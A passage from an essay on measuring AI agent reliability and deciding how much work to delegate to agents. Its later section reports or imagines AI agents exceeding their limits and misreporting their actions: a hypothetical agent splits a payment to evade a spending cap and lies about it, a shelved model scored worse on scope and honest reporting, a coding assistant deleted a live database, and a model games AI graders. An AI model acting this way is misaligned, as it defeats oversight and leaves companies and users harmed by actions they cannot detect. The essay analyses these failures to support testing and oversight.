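Their conclusion is easy to misread because they designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For a task that an agent completes with probability p, they define the consistency of its results as

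(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, and also 1 if it always fails. If an agent's success rate rises from 10% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.64 to 0, although the agent is plainly more useful. So the finding means that newer agents' behaviour hadn't become much more regular, which matters to someone who has to plan around the failures. Newer agents might still be trusted with many more tasks than older ones.

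Predictability may be the most valuable of the four for deciding how much to delegate. Suppose an agent fails 50 of 1,000 jobs and marks 100 as uncertain. If 45 of the failures are among those 100, a person who reviews the marked jobs can catch them, leaving five failures in the other 900, a rate of about 0.6%. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it fails, the 900 unreviewed jobs still have a failure rate of about 5%. The agent is equally accurate in both cases, but the company could safely leave it alone far more often in the first.

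Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average would conceal rare disasters. An agent that causes the worst kind of harm in 1% of tasks and none in the others would score 0.99 out of 1 for safety.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Most of these tests use tasks that a program can mark. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tried models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee, even though the two in the title lead Epoch's index of overall capability.

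An October trial with slightly older models, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, shows what that standard involves. Six models received 11 realistic tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

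In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch judged models' work against a rubric of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. If a model met every requirement, Epoch could hand the task over to it. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if a person had submitted it.

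If a model does the whole job properly 65% of the time, a manager could accept about two-thirds of its results as they are. If it instead meets 65% of the requirements, somebody has to go through every result to find what is missing, which may take nearly as long as doing the work.

One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes would have been particularly hard to catch. It ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader who saw only the write-up would have had no obvious reason to doubt it, which matters more here than the error rate.

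The trial is a limited guide to how much autonomy to give a model. With one attempt per task, it couldn't measure consistency, and its 11 tasks from one research group may not resemble other people's work. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Like other tests that leave out what models can already do, the trial therefore gives a lower average than it would across all of Epoch's work.

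The chart task is also a good example of how to delegate. Succeeding "most of the time" would be terrible for sending payments, but it is acceptable for charts because anyone can see that a chart is bad and ask for another. Epoch now partly automates this step, even though the model sometimes fails.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an agent's work on a real freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. The newer agents also had better supporting software, so the improvement may not come entirely from the models. Despite this rapid rise, a client who accepted every result would still have received work judged worse than a professional's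 about five times out of six.

### How much a silly mistake should count

A company can't test a model on every step of every job, so it has to infer some abilities from others. An employer can safely assume that an accountant who handles complicated tax law can also count invoices. The same kind of inference is unsafe for language models because they fail on easy questions, and this is the best argument for considering such failures when deciding how much autonomy to give a model. For example, a model that can design an experiment may still miss that its own settings ruined a fifth of the runs.

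Kelly and colleagues add that people can build a model into automated, urgent or critical work only if they are highly confident that the model will finish the work without failing. Such work may run without anyone watching, so a mistake that would amuse a user in a chat could go unnoticed.

Defenders of the models reply that the failures come from strange questions, which testers choose because models get them wrong. Few office jobs involve puzzles about chameleons that change colour. Tools also remove many of the errors. A model that miscounts words can run a program to count them, and an accounting system can reject a payment entry that doesn't match an invoice. Mollick (2026), who used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and lies in gaps that are harder to describe.

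Mollick's assessment fits the October trial, in which models did best on well-defined work such as coding and worst on tasks that called for broader judgement. But Fable 5.2 still made simple errors on Humanity's First Exam, where most of the models' mistakes were in visual perception. Such mistakes will rarely affect an agent that drafts letters, though they matter for one that operates software by looking at screenshots, because it has to judge the position of an object with every click.

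Tools help only if the model uses them on the right problem. Astra's experiment ran as programmed, but the error was in a number the model had chosen. A rule that flags any experiment with more than a few empty answers would have caught it, but a calculator wouldn't have.

Both arguments support testing the model on the actual job. A failure on a strange puzzle is a poor estimate of how often an agent will get invoices wrong, but it can help the company choose what to test. If a model ignores small changes to famous riddles, the company could give it an invoice that matches last month's except for a new account number. If it fails, the company has found a fault that matters for the job. If it handles many such invoices correctly, its failure on the riddles is no longer much of a reason to limit its autonomy.

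### Doing the task and staying within instructions

An agent can be reliable and still be unsuited to working unsupervised. Suppose two bookkeeping agents may each spend at most $10,000 per payment, and each has a bill for $15,000. The first misreads the bill and pays $1,500. This is a failure of reliability, which means doing the work correctly every time. The second reads the bill correctly, splits it into two payments to get around the limit, and reports that it made a single authorised payment. This is a failure of alignment, which means acting as the people in charge intend, even when the agent could finish the task by breaking a rule.

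In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment. The model was due out in October in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) says it was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28.

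Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) says one measured how well it stayed within the authorised scope of a task and the other how well it reported its actions. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) calls this a potentially dangerous combination. Users have a chance to stop an agent that exceeds its instructions if it reports this honestly, but if it misreports what it did, they may not find out until it has caused harm.

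More capability makes this problem worse, because an agent that is good at its job will also be better at getting around a limit. The problem also undermines the calculation for the 40-step job, because the checker's 90% catch rate assumes that errors are accidents. An agent that misreports its actions could hide the ones the checker needs to see. Any checker should therefore work from the bank's records, not the agent's summary.

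An ordinary stress test won't reveal much about whether an agent will follow its rules, since a question about Alice's brothers gives a model no reason to break one. A tester has to create a conflict, such as a bill that the agent can't pay within its limit, and see whether it stops to ask. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends recording prohibited actions that an agent attempted as well as those that the system blocked. If an agent tries to exceed its limit 20 times and the bank refuses every time, no money is lost, but the attempts show that the company can't safely remove the limit.

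The distinction isn't always clear from a single incident. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant may have lost track of the instructions, as models do with long lists, or treated finishing the task as more important. Repeating the situation with the instructions placed right before the action would help show which happened. If the deletions stop, forgetting is the more likely cause.

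GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, shows that a model can be strong in one of the two qualities and weak in the other. It had the best strict score on Humanity's First Exam. Yet *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles badly to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing answers an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's assessment, but it describes a fault that a test with short, clear questions and an answer key could easily miss.

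Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve the earlier model but objects to a private company making that decision. Customers have a related problem, because developers' release policies aren't designed to tell them whether a model is consistent enough for their work. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework concentrate on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They call for tests of dangerous abilities and for safeguards when a model has them, but they set no minimum pass^k for ordinary tasks.

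When testing for dangerous abilities, it makes sense to count even occasional success, because a model that helps an attacker once in ten tries may already be a threat. But a model can meet its developer's conditions for release and still be too inconsistent to pay a company's bills unsupervised. The company using the model is responsible for deciding how much inconsistency is acceptable and testing whether the model stays within that limit.
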